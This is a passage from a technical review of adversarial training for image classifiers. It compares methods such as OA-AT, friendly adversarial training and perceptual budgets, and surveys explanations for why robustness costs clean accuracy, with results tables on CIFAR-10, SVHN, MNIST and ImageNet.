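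In that comparison, Addepalli and colleagues counted attacks on an adversarially trained model as label-changing and attacks on a standard model as label-preserving, without having people label the images. Studies such as Gaziv and colleagues' make this assumption reasonable on average, but the assumption can't show that LPIPS keeps any particular image in its class. Addepalli and colleagues chose λ by looking at examples.

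#### Results and ablations

On most measures, OA-AT did better than AWP trained at the usual budgets. The last column uses Square Attack and RayS, two attacks that need no gradients. The robustness budgets are 8/255 and 16/255, except on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), where they are 4/255 and 12/255.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, smaller budget | Square and RayS, larger budget |
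|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | AWP | 91.91% | 75.72% | 35.49% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | OA-AT | 94.61% | 77.96% | 39.24% |

Training took about as long as AWP: seven and a quarter hours on one V100 chip for the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

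To find out which parts of OA-AT matter, Addepalli and colleagues removed them one at a time or together. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 16/255, no LPIPS or mixed targets | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Rising budget only | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Rising budget and mixed targets | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
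| Rising budget and LPIPS | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

The full method has 8.6 points more clean accuracy than the fixed-budget version. The rising budget accounts for 5.5 of those points, and the special handling of labels adds the other 3.1. The rising budget may help because a gradual increase makes optimization easier, or because the model spends most of its training at budgets where fewer labels change.

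The label handling had roughly the intended effect at 16/255. It lowered accuracy by 2.2 points under GAMA-PGD, which is more likely to change labels, and by 0.9 points under Square Attack. Both drops are small but larger than the variation between repeated runs, where standard deviations were below 0.2 points. Square Attack preserves labels, so a model that had become more sensitive only to real changes of class would have lost no accuracy under it.

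Some of OA-AT's advantage comes from doubling the image perturbation during AWP's weight-shifting step, a change unrelated to labels. Without it, accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 8/255 falls from 51.40% to 50.50%, close to the 50.06% of ordinary AWP.

#### Using the model's answer as the human one

On even steps, OA-AT uses the model's prediction for the attacked image in place of a person's. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by noting that large attacks on robust models tend to look like the class the model predicts. However, the model's prediction can change when a person's would not, or stay the same when a person's would change.

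If the picture still looks like a frog but the attack makes the model predict "deer", the mixed target trains the model toward its mistake. This is probably common, since the finished model predicts the original label for only 22.73% of images under GAMA-PGD at 16/255. For the model to agree with people, people would have to reject the original label on more than three quarters of the attacked images.

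If the model misses a real change of class, as the MNIST models did, it still predicts the old label for the attacked image, so the mixture doesn't reflect the change. OA-AT therefore can't correct the kind of excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found, except where the model is already sensitive to the change.

### Stopping attacks early

Several other methods keep the original labels and limit the attack. Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT), from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), counts how often the model misclassifies an image during a PGD attack and stops the attack when the count reaches a threshold, which rises during training. In the frog example, the attack would end soon after the model first classified the image as a deer, perhaps before it looked much like one.

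In Addepalli and colleagues' tests at 16/255, FAT's clean accuracy was 10 points higher than PGD training's (75.27% against 64.93%), but its accuracy under GAMA-PGD at the same budget was about four points lower. A related method, ATES, stops the attack when the probability of the leading wrong class exceeds that of the original class by a set margin. At 16/255 it reached only 66.78% clean accuracy, close to ordinary PGD training, so stopping the attack early doesn't always prevent the loss of clean accuracy.

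Both rules depend on when the model's prediction changes, so the attack continues if the model still predicts "frog" after people have started to see a deer.

### A budget for each image

The label-change distance varies between images, so a method could also give each image its own budget. *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training*, by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), estimates each budget from the model's performance. The budget goes up if the model withstands an attack slightly larger than the current budget, and down if the model fails at the current budget. For example, a budget of 6/255 might rise to 7/255 if the model withstands an attack of that size, or drop to 5/255 if the image is near the decision boundary.

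*CAT: Customized Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (2020) also raises the budget for images on which the model withstands the attack, and it makes an image's target label less confident as its budget grows. Unlike OA-AT's mixture, this adjustment doesn't depend on which class the altered image resembles.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) aims to increase the margin, which is the distance from an image to the model's decision boundary. For each correctly classified image, the method searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, then trains on the image with that perturbation added. It trains on misclassified images without perturbing them.

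In all three methods, the budget reflects how large a perturbation the model can withstand, which may be far from the distance at which people would change the label. If the model's prediction stays the same when an image changes in ways that matter to people, the method can keep increasing the budget for that image. This makes the problem worse unless the method has a sensible upper limit.

### Helper examples

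In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (2022), Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary too far away in some directions. To correct this, they add a helper example for each training image x. The helper is x + 2r, where r is the adversarial perturbation, and its label is the one that a separate, ordinarily trained network gives to x + r.

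At a budget of 8/255, the helper example x + 2r can be up to 16/255 from the original image x. Suppose the ordinary network classifies the attacked image of a frog as a deer. Training then uses the label "frog" at x + r and "deer" at x + 2r, so the decision boundary has to pass between them. This limits excess invariance beyond the budget while keeping robustness within it. However, the helper's label comes from a network that noise-like patterns can fool, so people may still clearly see a frog in an image labelled "deer".

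### Perceptual budgets

A more radical change is to replace the pixel norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021) limits the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images. This budget can allow a slight colour shift across the whole image, which has a large pixel norm, while ruling out a change with a smaller pixel norm that strongly affects the activations of the network used to compute LPIPS. Because the budget isn't specific to one kind of alteration, training with it can also protect against attacks that recolour or warp images.

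OA-AT uses LPIPS differently, as a penalty within a pixel budget. Someone still has to choose the size of a perceptual budget and check that perturbations within it preserve the label. Whether they do can depend on which network measures the distance, as Addepalli and colleagues' trouble with AlexNet shows. A better network can't remove the problem entirely, because a perfectly aligned distance would amount to a perfect classifier.

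### Checking a budget before training

Researchers sometimes adjust the budget by eye. Teymourian and colleagues chose 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale kidney-cell images, to avoid changing labels by accident. They kept 8/255 for PathMNIST, even though they note that its classes are closer together than those of CIFAR-10. Addepalli and colleagues set the limit for imperceptible changes on SVHN at 4/255 because many of its images have low contrast. A more careful check could go like this:

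1. **Rule out impossible budgets.** Stay below the grey-square limit, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Also compute the distance between each image and the nearest one from another class, since no classifier can be robust at both if they are within 2ε of each other. Passing this test proves little, because an alteration can change an image's class without reproducing another image in the dataset.
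2. **Choose a varied sample.** Include every class, small objects and plenty of low-contrast images. Addepalli and colleagues found by inspection that low-contrast pictures change class at smaller budgets, which makes sense, since a faint outline needs only a small change to cover it.
3. **Attack the most robust model available.** Use several budgets, aim for particular classes as well as any wrong answer, and add a few edits by hand. (Attacks on standard models rarely change what people see.)
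4. **Have people label the images without seeing the originals.** Mix in unaltered images to measure ordinary mistakes, and include a "no class" option. Several raters per image make it easier to separate a real change of label from one person's error.
5. **Use enough images.** If the true rate of label changes were 2.8%, as it seems to be on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a random sample of 50 would contain none about a quarter of the time. Finding none in 300 would put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for images and attacks like those in the sample.
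6. **Run a short training test at several budgets.** Record clean accuracy, the loss on attacked training images, and accuracy under both the training attack and a stronger one. If a large budget fails, try starting from a model trained at a smaller one before blaming the labels.

As an automatic alternative, Shaeiri and colleagues suggest raising the budget a little each epoch and stopping when the training loss suddenly jumps. On MNIST, raising it by 0.01 per epoch produced a model with 91% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. The schedules they tried on CIFAR-10 gave poor robustness or led to overfitting. Even where the method works, it finds the largest budget at which the network can be trained, which on MNIST is well past the point where people start to read a different digit.

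## Why robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, even at budgets where labels rarely change. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method lowered it by about eight points at 8/255, where label changes seem too rare to account for all of the loss. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the rest, and more than one can be true. The most accurate patterns in the data may be fragile, robust learning may need more examples, the models may be too simple, or the objective may train them to give wrong answers.

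### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_(d+1): independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1

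Their example uses p = 0.95. For the other two values, take d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03.

Each weak feature has a mean only 0.03 standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label just 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average still has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁.

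Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. In this problem, that is about five points below the clean accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features.

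A cleverer combination of the features can't avoid the conflict:

1. Take an input with y = +1 and x₁ = +1, and shift its weak features as above. It now looks exactly like an ordinary input with y = −1 whose x₁ happens to be wrong.
2. Inputs whose x₁ is wrong make up 5% of the data. A classifier with a clean error of 1% can therefore misclassify at most a fifth of them.
3. The classifier can't tell the attacked inputs from these ordinary ones, so it keeps the original label for at most a fifth of the attacked inputs too.

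A classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. More data can't raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution.

Whether the attack changes the true label depends on the oracle. Someone who knew the whole distribution would change their answer after the attack, since the shifted features make −1 more likely, but someone who looked only at x₁ would not. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people may resemble the second observer. People score lower than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models also use brittle patterns that people ignore.

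Experiments on MNIST give some evidence that real data behave like this. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight to pixels that are only weakly related to the label, while an adversarially trained one ignores pixels whose relation to the label is below a certain strength. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weakly related ones raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

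### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict is not inherent in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The last column below gives half the smallest such distance between training images, which is the largest budget at which the permitted regions around images of different classes don't overlap.

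| Dataset | Budget tested | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest budget without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

(Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The figures for it and for SVHN leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.)

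If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust up to r. Yang and colleagues prove this by constructing one. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An image altered by at most r is still within r of its own class. Every other class was at least 2r away, so it is still at least r away, and the answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the measured distances between classes would allow such a classifier up to a budget of 0.106, or 27/255.

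The theorem guarantees only that a classifier can keep the dataset's labels throughout these regions. The distances are between images in the dataset, and nobody has labelled the points in between. In MNIST, the classes are 0.737 apart, so a classifier could be perfectly robust in the usual sense at a budget of 0.3. Yet Tramèr and colleagues could turn at least a fifth of digits into other digits within that budget, and the perfectly robust classifier would get all of those altered digits wrong. In CIFAR-10, the separation allows a budget of 27/255, but perturbations of 8/255 can already change some images' true labels.

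A second problem is that the theorem applies to every image a class could contain, while the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any images of different classes that are close together must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. They also point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' problem are not separated, because x₁ is sometimes wrong and normal variables are unbounded.

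But a sample from that problem would easily pass the separation test. Two inputs from opposite classes differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. With 10,000 such features, the largest difference is almost certain to exceed 4 for every pair, even among billions of pairs. That is more than 60 times the budget of 0.06. A classifier could fit the whole sample robustly, but it couldn't be both accurate and robust on new inputs. Large distances between sampled inputs therefore don't rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

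Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a family of problems in which the label always equals the sign of the last coordinate, so a simple linear classifier can learn to predict it perfectly from ordinary data. Each problem also has a perfectly robust classifier, but that classifier depends on a function of the other coordinates that can assign any labels to the corners of a hypercube. With 20 of these coordinates, the hypercube has about a million corners, and the labels of some corners give no information about the labels of the rest.

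Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that the problem with real networks is how well they generalize to new images. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, a gap of 16.3 points. The gap for an ordinary network was 6.2 points. On attacked images, the adversarially trained network's gap was almost 50 points.

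They narrowed these gaps with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. The best ordinary network got 96.7% on clean images, so dropout recovered nearly half of the lost clean accuracy. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where it raised TRADES's clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

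### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem in which a robust classifier exists but takes many more examples to learn than a non-robust one. Each input is x = yθ + noise, where the label y is +1 or −1 and θ is a fixed list of d numbers with an average size of about 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4), so the noise is much larger than the signal when d is large.

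A single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result, θ plus noise, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the contributions from θ add up to about d, while the noise mostly cancels.

Noise in the weights matters much more under attack. An attacker who can move every coordinate by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise doesn't cancel in that sum. When the weights are learned from one example, they are mostly noise and the sum is about d^(5/4), so even a small ε can lower the score by more than the signal, which has size d. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the signal is large enough to withstand the attack once n reaches roughly ε²√d.

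Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do better than this by more than a logarithmic factor. At a fixed ε, the number of examples therefore grows with √d, which is about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and 390 for an ImageNet photograph. (These show only how the requirement grows, since the formula has unknown constants.)

In another version of the problem, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 can be robust after seeing one example. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, which helps explain why robustness is much easier to learn there.

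This account explains low robust accuracy better than it explains lost clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) addresses clean accuracy directly, using a problem in which the right answer is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Most inputs are already whole numbers, and the permitted perturbations are too small to change the rounding. The correct function is a staircase, but a straight line fits nearly all the inputs.

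With 40 noisy examples, ordinary training fits a straight line and does well. Robust training has to make the function flat around each training point, so it fits a staircase, and it makes large errors at steps where it has no examples. With 25,000 examples, which cover every step, robust training does better than ordinary training. It does worse on small samples because the robust function is more complicated. The loss function has no false minima and no perturbation changes the right answer, so neither of these can explain the errors.

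*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives a simpler case, in which adding a correctly labelled example makes a model worse. Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 1, 0 and 5. One training example, (0, 0, 1), determines the third weight, so a learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data will pick 0, 0 and 5. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is 1, changes the learner's weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, the average error rises.

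If a shortage of examples were the whole explanation, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training should shrink as the dataset grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did when they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, and they extrapolate that enough data would eliminate it. But Tsipras and colleagues, who used ℓ2 budgets, found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when data were scarce and fell behind ordinary training as the dataset grew. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (2020) also argues that extra data can widen the gap.

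Theoretical work by Min and colleagues suggests how both could be right. According to the summary in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, the loss of accuracy under small perturbations first grows with the number of training examples, then shrinks to nothing. If the perturbations are large enough to change the right answer, some loss remains however much data there is. The experiments on real images may have covered different parts of such a curve, though Min and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations.

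### Too simple a model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposes that an accurate and robust classifier may exist but be too complex for the family of models in use. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give his result for linear classifiers on one particular problem:

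robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0

As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach 100%. No linear classifier can avoid this, however much data it is trained on, but a more flexible model could.

Limited capacity could explain why Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed under adversarial training, but it can't alone explain why larger networks lose accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues report a network that reached 100% accuracy on the training images both with and without an attack, so it had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on those images. It scored only 87.3% on clean test images.

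Complexity can matter even when a model is large enough to represent the robust function. In the staircase problem, such a model still needs more examples to learn that function, so the complexity and sample-size explanations partly overlap.

### A target that doesn't follow the input

The usual objective can also penalize a model for correct outputs. Pang and colleagues point out that if the true label probabilities change within the budget, a model that outputs them exactly does not minimize the usual robust error, because that error compares its outputs on perturbed images with the probabilities at the original image.

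Suppose that two equally common images, A and B, are within the budget of each other. The true probability of "cat" is 80% for A and 40% for B. Measure error as the largest difference from the target probability that an attacker can cause:

| Model's probability of "cat" | Usual robust error | Error if the target follows the input | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for A, 40% for B (the truth) | 0.4 | 0 | 70% |
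| 60% for both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |

If an attacker replaces A with B, the truthful model's answer is 40 points below the target for A. The flat model halves this error by giving both images the same answer, but it classifies B as a cat and loses ten points of clean accuracy. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the flat model scores better on the training objective.

Pang and colleagues therefore propose the error whose target changes with the input, which they call the self-consistent robust error (SCORE). In practice, the method must use bounds on this error because datasets don't contain the true probabilities.

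How much of the lost accuracy this explains depends on how quickly the probabilities change. Most CIFAR-10 images keep their class at 8/255, but some may still become more ambiguous, as Bartoldson and colleagues' picture of a horse did.

### Bounds from 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson calculate how far robust training can move the decision boundary between two classes when the model can take any shape. They compare the boundaries of the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one. The two are at most a constant times ε apart if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. The result requires one class to overtake the other at a definite rate as an input crosses the boundary, and it applies within any bounded region.

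An earlier bound, by two of the same researchers, had ε^(1/(d+2)) in place of √ε. With ε = 0.01 and 3,072 dimensions, that is 0.9985, which is hardly a limit at all, while √ε is 0.1. (Both still need multiplying by constants that depend on the data, and the new constants typically grow with the number of dimensions too.)

Moving a classifier's boundary a small distance can greatly reduce its accuracy if many inputs lie close to the boundary. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, almost every input is within 0.06 of the boundary of the classifier that averages the weak features, so moving that boundary by 0.06 could change the classifier's output for nearly all inputs.

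The bound also holds for finite datasets, but only if the number of examples grows like (1/ε)^(Cd), where C is between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 0.031 and d = 3,072, this number has at least 6,900 digits. The theorem shows that robust training need not move the boundary far in principle, but it does not guarantee this for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) study how well a classifier learned from n examples can perform. They measure its excess error, which is how much its error exceeds that of the best ordinary classifier on clean inputs. Under attack, the excess error is roughly the excess error on clean inputs plus the probability that an input lies close enough to the classifier's boundary for an attack to change the prediction.

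Accuracy and robustness conflict when one class has small islands inside the other's region. A classifier can ignore an island and misclassify the inputs there, or it can keep the island and add a boundary that attackers can exploit. In a simple one-dimensional case where the class probability changes at a steady rate, ignoring an island of width h adds about h² to the error under attack, while keeping it adds about r, the attack radius. A classifier that faces attacks should therefore ignore islands narrower than about √r, although one that doesn't should keep them if it has enough data to find them.

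The result is a range of attack radii in which no method can attain both the best rate for clean error and the best rate for error under attack. If the class probabilities are equally smooth in every direction, the range is:

n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)) ≪ r ≪ 1

Here d is the number of dimensions and β measures smoothness. The theorem covers fairly rough cases, where β is at most 1, and assumes that points where the two classes are almost equally likely are not too rare.

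With d = 1, β = 1 and a million examples, the range runs from about 0.0001 to well below 1. At r = 0.001, with one typical setting for how often the classes are nearly equally likely, the best excess error under attack is about 0.0056. For a method that also learns clean inputs at the best rate, it is about 0.01. These figures leave out the constants. Both errors approach zero as the dataset grows and the radius shrinks with it, but the ratio between them slowly increases.

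The theorem can't directly explain the results on CIFAR-10. With 3,072 dimensions and a million examples, the lower end of the range is about 0.99, so hardly any radius qualifies. The theorem mainly shows that the conflict can exist even for very flexible models and the best possible learning method. Zhang, Peng and Yang also count the original label as correct after an attack, so part of the trade-off they measure comes from inputs whose most likely label has changed.

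### The measured cost

The explanations imply different remedies. More examples should help if data are scarce, but not if the best patterns are fragile or the target is wrong. The table shows how much extra images have helped on CIFAR-10. All rows but the last come from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* and use a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255. The last row uses AutoAttack, which is stronger.

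| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 unlabelled | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD | 500,000 unlabelled | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best model | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

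The researchers trained an ordinary network on the labelled images, used it to label the unlabelled ones, and then trained a robust network on both sets. With PGD, this raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. The extra images also help ordinary training, so the fairest comparison is between models trained on the same data. In that comparison, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for PGD, and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES.

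Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model is only 1.5 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network in the first row. But it is far larger and was trained on far more images, and an ordinary network with the same advantages would probably do better than 95.2%. Their scaling law also suggests that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic data. A shortage of data clearly explains a good part of the lost accuracy, but these results don't show that more data would recover all of it.

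On ImageNet, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report figures for four strong models, all adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and tested on the same 1,000 images:

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
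| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were among the 24 highest-ranked models on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard in February 2025. The two largest models are better on both measures, which fits the idea that robustness needs more capacity. But they also differ from the smaller models in architecture, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule with weaker data augmentation, so size may not be the only reason. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

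Adversarial training tends to reduce clean accuracy less when the perturbation budget is smaller. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, about a third of the usual ImageNet budget, and measured 93.5% clean accuracy for ordinary training and 90.3% for PGD training. TRADES with a low weight on robustness reached 92.3% clean accuracy and still had 79.9% accuracy under attack.

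### When robust training helps clean accuracy

Training for robustness does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, Yang and colleagues trained a network with TRADES that classified 99.59% of clean images correctly and 98.73% under attack. With ordinary training, the same network classified 99.51% of clean images correctly, so robustness did not lower its clean accuracy.

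Adversarial training improves accuracy more when data are scarce. A small training set may not contain enough examples to show which variations are irrelevant, and adversarial training supplies that information. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on small subsets of MNIST, and much less on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. As they added examples, adversarial training began to reduce accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also found the largest gain with few MNIST examples, but in their experiments standard and adversarial training ended up equally accurate. They attribute the different result to their starting point for training, which made optimization work better.

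The staircase problem suggests when to expect robust training to do better than ordinary training. If all the steps have the same height, the right answer is a flat line, which is both simple and robust. Robust training then does better because it is less affected by noise in the labels.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* reports a CIFAR-10 experiment with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. For each training image, the method tried ten random combinations and trained on the worst. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Adding unlabelled images raised these to 95.8% and 75.1%. Learning to recognize tilted trucks probably also helps a model recognize trucks in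 new photographs, whereas resisting ℓ∞ perturbations may require it to ignore faint patterns that would have improved its accuracy.

Adversarial images can also improve large-scale training. Pang and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Xie and colleagues, whose AdvProp method trains a network on clean and adversarial images together. The network normalizes the two kinds separately, so the unusual statistics of the adversarial images don't distort how it processes clean ones. AdvProp is meant to improve recognition of ordinary images, and the finished model doesn't have to withstand strong attacks.

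## Robust and non-robust features

In Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem, the most accurate classifier relies on thousands of weak features that a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real image datasets contain similar features, and that attacks on ordinary models work by reversing them.

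Ilyas and colleagues argue that a model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples because it has learned something true about the data. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. This account is less encouraging than earlier explanations, which mostly treated adversarial examples as faults caused by overfitting or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. If those were the only causes, better-trained models would gradually stop having adversarial examples.

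### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. They shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, each feature has two scores:

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

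A feature's usefulness is its correlation with the label. Its robust usefulness is the correlation that remains after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature is robust if its robust usefulness is above zero, and non-robust if it is below zero, in which case the attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a simple formula:

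robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · s

Here s is the furthest the scaled feature can move per unit of budget. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, for example, the reliable feature x₁ matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and its s is 1. The average of the 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. Over both classes together, its standard deviation is √(0.03² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.032. Dividing the average by this gives it a usefulness of 0.95 but also raises its s to about 32.

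| ℓ∞ budget | Robust usefulness of x₁ | Robust usefulness of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 0.06 | 0.84 | −0.95 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −30.7 |

The average is a robust feature at a budget of 0.01 and a non-robust one at 0.06, and it changes at 0.03. Even x₁ becomes non-robust above 0.9. Calling a feature robust is therefore not very informative unless the norm and budget are specified.

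The definition also keeps the original label y for the altered input, as adversarial training does. When the perturbation budget exceeds the distance at which the true label changes, a feature that correctly follows the new class therefore counts as non-robust, while the overly robust features that Tramèr and colleagues describe count as robust.

### Keeping only what a robust model uses

If non-robust features make models fragile, removing them from the training data should make an ordinarily trained model more robust. Nobody knows how to delete them directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep. On CIFAR-10, they did the following:

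1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Write g(x) for its representation of an image x, meaning the outputs of its last hidden layer.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image in 1,000 small gradient steps to bring its representation as close as possible to g(x). The pixel values must stay valid, but the total change has no limit.
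4. Put the result into a new training set with the label y.
5. Repeat this for every training image, train a new network on the new set in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

Because the starting image is chosen at random, whatever remains of it has no relation to y, and only the patterns that the robust network responds to should still predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with the representation of an ordinary network. Those images mostly look like their starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person.

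| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third network never trained against an attack, yet it classified almost half of the test images correctly at a perturbation budget of 0.25. Architecture and training method therefore can't be the only causes of ordinary models' fragility. Networks with other architectures gave the same result, so the new images don't simply encode the first network's weights.

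A network trained on the new images gains only part of the adversarially trained network's robustness. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network is more than three times as accurate. Some of the gap is ordinary failure to generalize. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained on the new images correctly classified 77.3% of its training images, 62.5% of unseen images processed the same way, and 48.3% of the original test images.

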